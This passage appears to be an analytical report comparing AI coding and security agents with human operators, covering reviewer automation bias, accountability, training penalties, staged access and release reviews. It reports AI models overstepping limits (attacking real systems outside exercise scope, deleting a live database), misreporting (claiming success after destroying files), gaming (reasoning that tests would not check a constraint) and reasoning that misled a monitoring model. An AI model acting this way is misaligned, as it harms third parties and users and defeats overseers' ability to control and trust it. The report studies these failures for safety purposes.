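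A reviewer who trusts the model can also become dependent on it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. If an agent makes one bad change in 1,000, its reviewer will find nothing wrong with the other 999 and may stop reading closely. Some people stop checking altogether, as Alexey Grigorev did when he let Claude Code carry out its own changes.

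A reviewer who relies too much on an improved model can cancel out the improvement without making the system less safe than it was before. If an agent makes one bad change in 100 and an attentive reviewer misses a tenth of those, one in 1,000 of all changes is a bad one that gets through. If a better agent makes only one bad change in 1,000, the reviewer could approve everything unread and the same proportion would get through. The danger is greater if the agent's remaining errors are more serious than before, or if the company gives the agent more power because it believes somebody is still checking.

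The best evidence for skilled reviewers comes from the Army's communications trials, in which graduate teams in the top aptitude category were more than twice as likely to find at least three faults as teams just above the middle of the range. But those teams had been told to look for faults, whereas a code reviewer reads changes that look finished, and usually are, and has to notice when something is wrong.

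Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A person who knows less than the model, such as a junior engineer reviewing a strong agent's work, may likewise reject good changes and approve bad ones that reflect a misunderstanding they share with the agent.

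### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, some customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's shopping site and app. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking service Downdetector, and Amazon blamed a software deployment. On 10 March its retail technology teams met to discuss this and other recent outages. Accounts conflict on what the company decided about AI.

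The *Financial Times* obtained internal Amazon emails and briefings, one of which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the newspaper's report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that the meeting would be used partly to introduce new safeguards. One would require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes this rule as already in force.

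Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It said that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A change based on a model's bad advice is AI-assisted even if it contains no AI-written code, and managers may have dropped or narrowed the rule announced in the email. But public information doesn't show whether the rule ever took effect. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it had a reason to play down their part in the outages.

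Allowing only senior staff to approve changes is a plausible way to apply an ability threshold, because everyone can still propose them. But seniority is only a rough measure of skill at finding faults. Years of experience predict job performance poorly, although promotion to a senior post normally depends on more than experience.

The rule would also concentrate the work on a few people. If eight engineers each submitted ten AI-assisted changes a day to one senior colleague, that colleague would have six minutes for each and no time for anything else. By SPAR-H's multipliers, an expert with barely enough time would miss 5 per cent of faults, while an unhurried engineer of normal experience would miss 1 per cent. The multipliers were designed for reactor operators and are at best a rough guide here.

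A company could reserve its senior engineers' review time for changes that are hard to reverse or affect many customers. It could also give reviewers information that does not come from the model, such as the result of a trial run that lists every record a command would delete. This addresses the dependence that Whaley and colleagues describe, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation is likely to accept its account of the situation. To test whether senior reviewers catch more faults, the company could plant known faults among the changes in a test system and count how many each reviewer finds.

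## Whether accountability, experience and caution carry over to models

Managers trust experienced staff with critical systems partly because those staff face consequences for serious failures, remember their earlier failures, and slow down when a mistake would be permanent. A company that gives a model similar access relies on substitutes for all three.

### What the threat of a sanction does

When a regulator withdraws an operator's licence, it removes one unsafe person from the controls and warns everyone else. The warning can affect only what people choose to do. The operator at Davis-Besse who pressed the wrong buttons already meant to press the right ones, so fear for his licence could not have helped him. Violations do involve a choice, and in the simplest economic account of deterrence a person gives up a shortcut if

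chance of detection × penalty > benefit of the shortcut.

A severe penalty does little if detection is very unlikely. Airline pilots can lose their licences, yet crews deliberately broke a procedure on about half of the flights in the cockpit audits. The observers had promised not to report them, but ordinary flights have no observer. Under pressure, people can also learn to hide what they don't know, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did.

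Given these limits, someone who wants to use models can reply that sanctions improve reliability only through the procedures they enforce. A completed checklist protects passengers whether the pilot completed it out of fear or habit. Software can make such a step compulsory for an agent. Railway has extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion, so the delay protects a customer's data even though an agent has no job to lose.

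The reply is right about steps that can be specified in advance, but procedures can't cover every situation. Nobody can list every stray key that an agent might find in an unrelated file, as PocketOS's agent did. Fear of blame is a crude motive, but it works even in situations that nobody foresaw. An engineer who finds a stray key has a personal reason to ask before using it, because they would have to explain themselves afterwards. The same motive can lead people to refuse a manager's unsafe order.

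Users can threaten a model, but the threat is only more text in the request. Schneier and Sanders recall that early users of ChatGPT seemed to get better answers when they offered it a cash tip or threatened it with punishment. Nothing happened to the model if it failed, and a user would have to test whether such a threat still had any effect on a newer model.

Training is a closer counterpart to penalties. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A low score for crossing a boundary changes later conduct, as a penalty is meant to. Anthropic, for example, takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

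The weakness is that the score depends on what the grader detects. Anthropic's classifiers flagged roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos 5, for reasoning that identified a constraint and then justified bypassing it. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, the justification was that the tests would not check the constraint.

### Who answers for a model's errors

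A model can't bear the consequences of an accident, so people have to, and they may disagree about who should. The Stack describes two opposite responses. After Replit's agent deleted a live database, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and called the deletion "unacceptable". Amazon blamed its December 2025 outage on an engineer who had given the company's coding agent overly broad permissions.

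Blaming either the user or the developer may be fair in a particular case. For reliability, it matters that the people held responsible for an accident can prevent the next one. An engineer using an agent can narrow its permissions but can't retrain the model. The model's developer can, but doesn't know which of a customer's databases is irreplaceable. Developers have less reason to improve the model's conduct if users always take the blame, and users have less reason to keep backups if the blame always falls on developers.

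New laws put some of the duty on developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and sometimes to models used only inside the company, if the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. But the Californian act addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The loss of a car rental company's bookings is far smaller than that, so contracts and ordinary liability law have to determine who pays.

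### Earlier errors as a bad example

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so an accident doesn't affect how it does its next task unless somebody describes the accident in the text the model receives. Within a single task, earlier errors stay in the text. A person would take them as a warning, but a model computes a likely continuation of the text, which may be more errors if the text is already full of them.

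Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have had an 86 per cent chance.

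The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

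Larger models handled long histories much better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. A manager who chose a larger model for its higher ability would therefore not have prevented this decline.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained to write out their working were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their working did not refer back to those answers. For models without this training, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

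Leading models now reason before they answer, but that may not solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues warn that adding numbers has few of the complications of real work, where there are many possible actions and more than one correct plan. An agent halfway through a repair also can't ignore what it has done so far, because its actions have changed the system it is working on.

Later evidence suggests that a reasoning model's own earlier activity can still mislead it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computers during security exercises. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Investigators replayed parts of Mythos 5's run from the most serious incident and inserted a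 reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the text, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three turns did.

Here the model was continuing a course of action, which differs slightly from the repeated arithmetic slips that Sinha and colleagues measured, but the practical advice is similar. An instruction given at the start of a long job may have less effect later, and a fresh copy of the model may judge the situation better than the one that has been working on it.

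Repair is harder still if the agent is wrong about what it has done. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini agent tried to create a folder and did not detect that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them, and reported success. When the user asked it to undo the change, it looked for the files in the missing folder. After Replit's agent deleted the database, it told its user that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should rely on people or on separate systems, such as a log of every operation or backups that the agent can't alter.

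### Corrections that reach every copy

A person's experience mostly stays with that person. Nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island about the earlier misreading at Davis-Besse, so they repeated it. But a developer that learns from one accident can change the language model that every customer uses.

OpenAI did something like this in 2026 with a model it had trained for long tasks. A limited group of staff used the model and saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's training.

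Anthropic has measured how much its newer models differ from Mythos 5. The table gives results from simulated scenarios, some of which reproduce parts of the incidents.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a severely harmful action in a security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment during other technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
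| Average score for biased reasoning (1 is best, 10 worst) | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

No engineer could pass on a lesson to thousands of colleagues as completely as this. However, most of the improvement came before Anthropic understood the incidents, as a side effect of other changes in training, and the company has not found a single cause of the bias. Unless it knows why its models became more careful, it can't be sure that they will stay that way.

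A bad decision spreads as fast as a good one. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in accepting failure and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake.

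### Models that explained away the evidence

Much of the trust people place in a skilled operator rests on what the operator does when unsure. Suppose that finishing a task is worth *G*, that damaging a real system would cost *H*, and that the operator doesn't know whether the system is real or a test copy. Going ahead makes sense only if the chance that it is real is below

*G* / *H*.

If the damage would cost 1,000 times what the task is worth, the operator should stop unless that chance is under 1 in 1,000.

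Mythos 5 did not act this way. Investigators paused a replay of its run and asked how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent or less and defended its next step. Across all the cases in which the model stated some risk of real harm and investigators then asked this question, it retracted the statement in 56 per cent and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent.

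The model could recognise evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. Adding stronger evidence affected its written reasoning more than its actions. At one decision point, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of replays with the added evidence, up from about 11 per cent without it, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without it. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time.

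Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model interacted with the company's system in 69 per cent of replays. That fell to 23 per cent when a notice said that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator gave a direct instruction. When investigators asked who had authorised the attack, the model always acknowledged that nobody had. If a colleague had asked that question at the time, it might have prevented the harm.

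An early version of Opus 4.6 showed more caution at first. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for ending it did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into systems outside the exercise. A person in that position could have called someone or stopped work and left.

This may be partly because so much of a model's training takes place in simulations, where "this is not real" is usually correct. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards that conclusion when they are uncertain. A trainee reactor operator also spends many hours in a simulator, but rarely has to work out from the instruments alone whether the reactor is real.

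Reason's substitution test is easier to carry out with models than with people, because investigators can put other models in the same situation. Anthropic replayed the incidents with nine models, starting just before the harmful steps. In replays of Mythos 5's run, Mythos 5 held back at the decisive moment about 23 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always held back, so the fault seems to lie largely with Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and an unreleased research model almost never held back in replays of the research model's run, which suggests the situation would have misled many models. These replays are only a rough guide, because they covered a single turn and made each model continue from another's actions.

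A just culture depends on honest accounts of what happened, and these are harder to get from models. In July Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when investigators described the question as private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Its reasoning also misled another model that was monitoring its actions. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could see the reasoning, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results.

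This doesn't mean that models are reckless in ordinary jobs. The models had instructions to attack something in these exercises, and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use, and it found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Still, three of the four models involved were models it had released or an early version of one, and some models also tried to cross boundaries in simulated software and data work that involved no hacking.

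### Access in stages

Reactor operators get access in steps, and AI companies have started to do something similar with models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the most advanced models train without live internet access. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

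These reviews can stop a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

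Although a high score on a licensing examination gets a candidate access to the reactor, a model that scores well in certain dangerous skills faces more restrictions, because the score also measures how much harm it could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model even during development, whether or not the company intends to release it.

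The framework also leaves the decision to the company. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. This resembles the self-supervision that Lewis Strauss wanted for reactor owners but Congress refused to allow.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,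 pledged in September.

### What a release review can miss

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence: fixed tests that measure known risks, monitoring of what a model does during training and use, and adversarial audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Each can reveal a problem, but a result that shows no problem is harder to interpret.

Models often recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of the worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test, as pilots might in front of an observer. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference.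 Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A test score therefore depends partly on what the model infers about the test's purpose, and a reviewer can't assume that the score always understates how well the model will do in real use.

Reviewers also can't test situations they haven't thought of. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict its four incidents because the company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The company has since added such an exercise.

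Even a realistic test may be too small. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which a model attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have only a 4 per cent chance of including such an attack. Yet in the simulated version of the exercise, where the conditions were deliberately bad, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. A low average rate can therefore hide a very high rate in the rare circumstances where an operator's judgement matters most.

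Aviation and nuclear power deal with this partly through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as an aspiration and acknowledges that equally rigorous ones are hard to make for AI, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

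Until such arguments exist, limited use also serves as a test. OpenAI's staff found failures this way that earlier tests had missed. A company would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 23,500 runs. A developer with thousands of employees can accumulate that many before release, but a hospital trying out one agent on its own database can't, so the hospital has to rely largely on the developer's evidence and on limits to what the agent can destroy.
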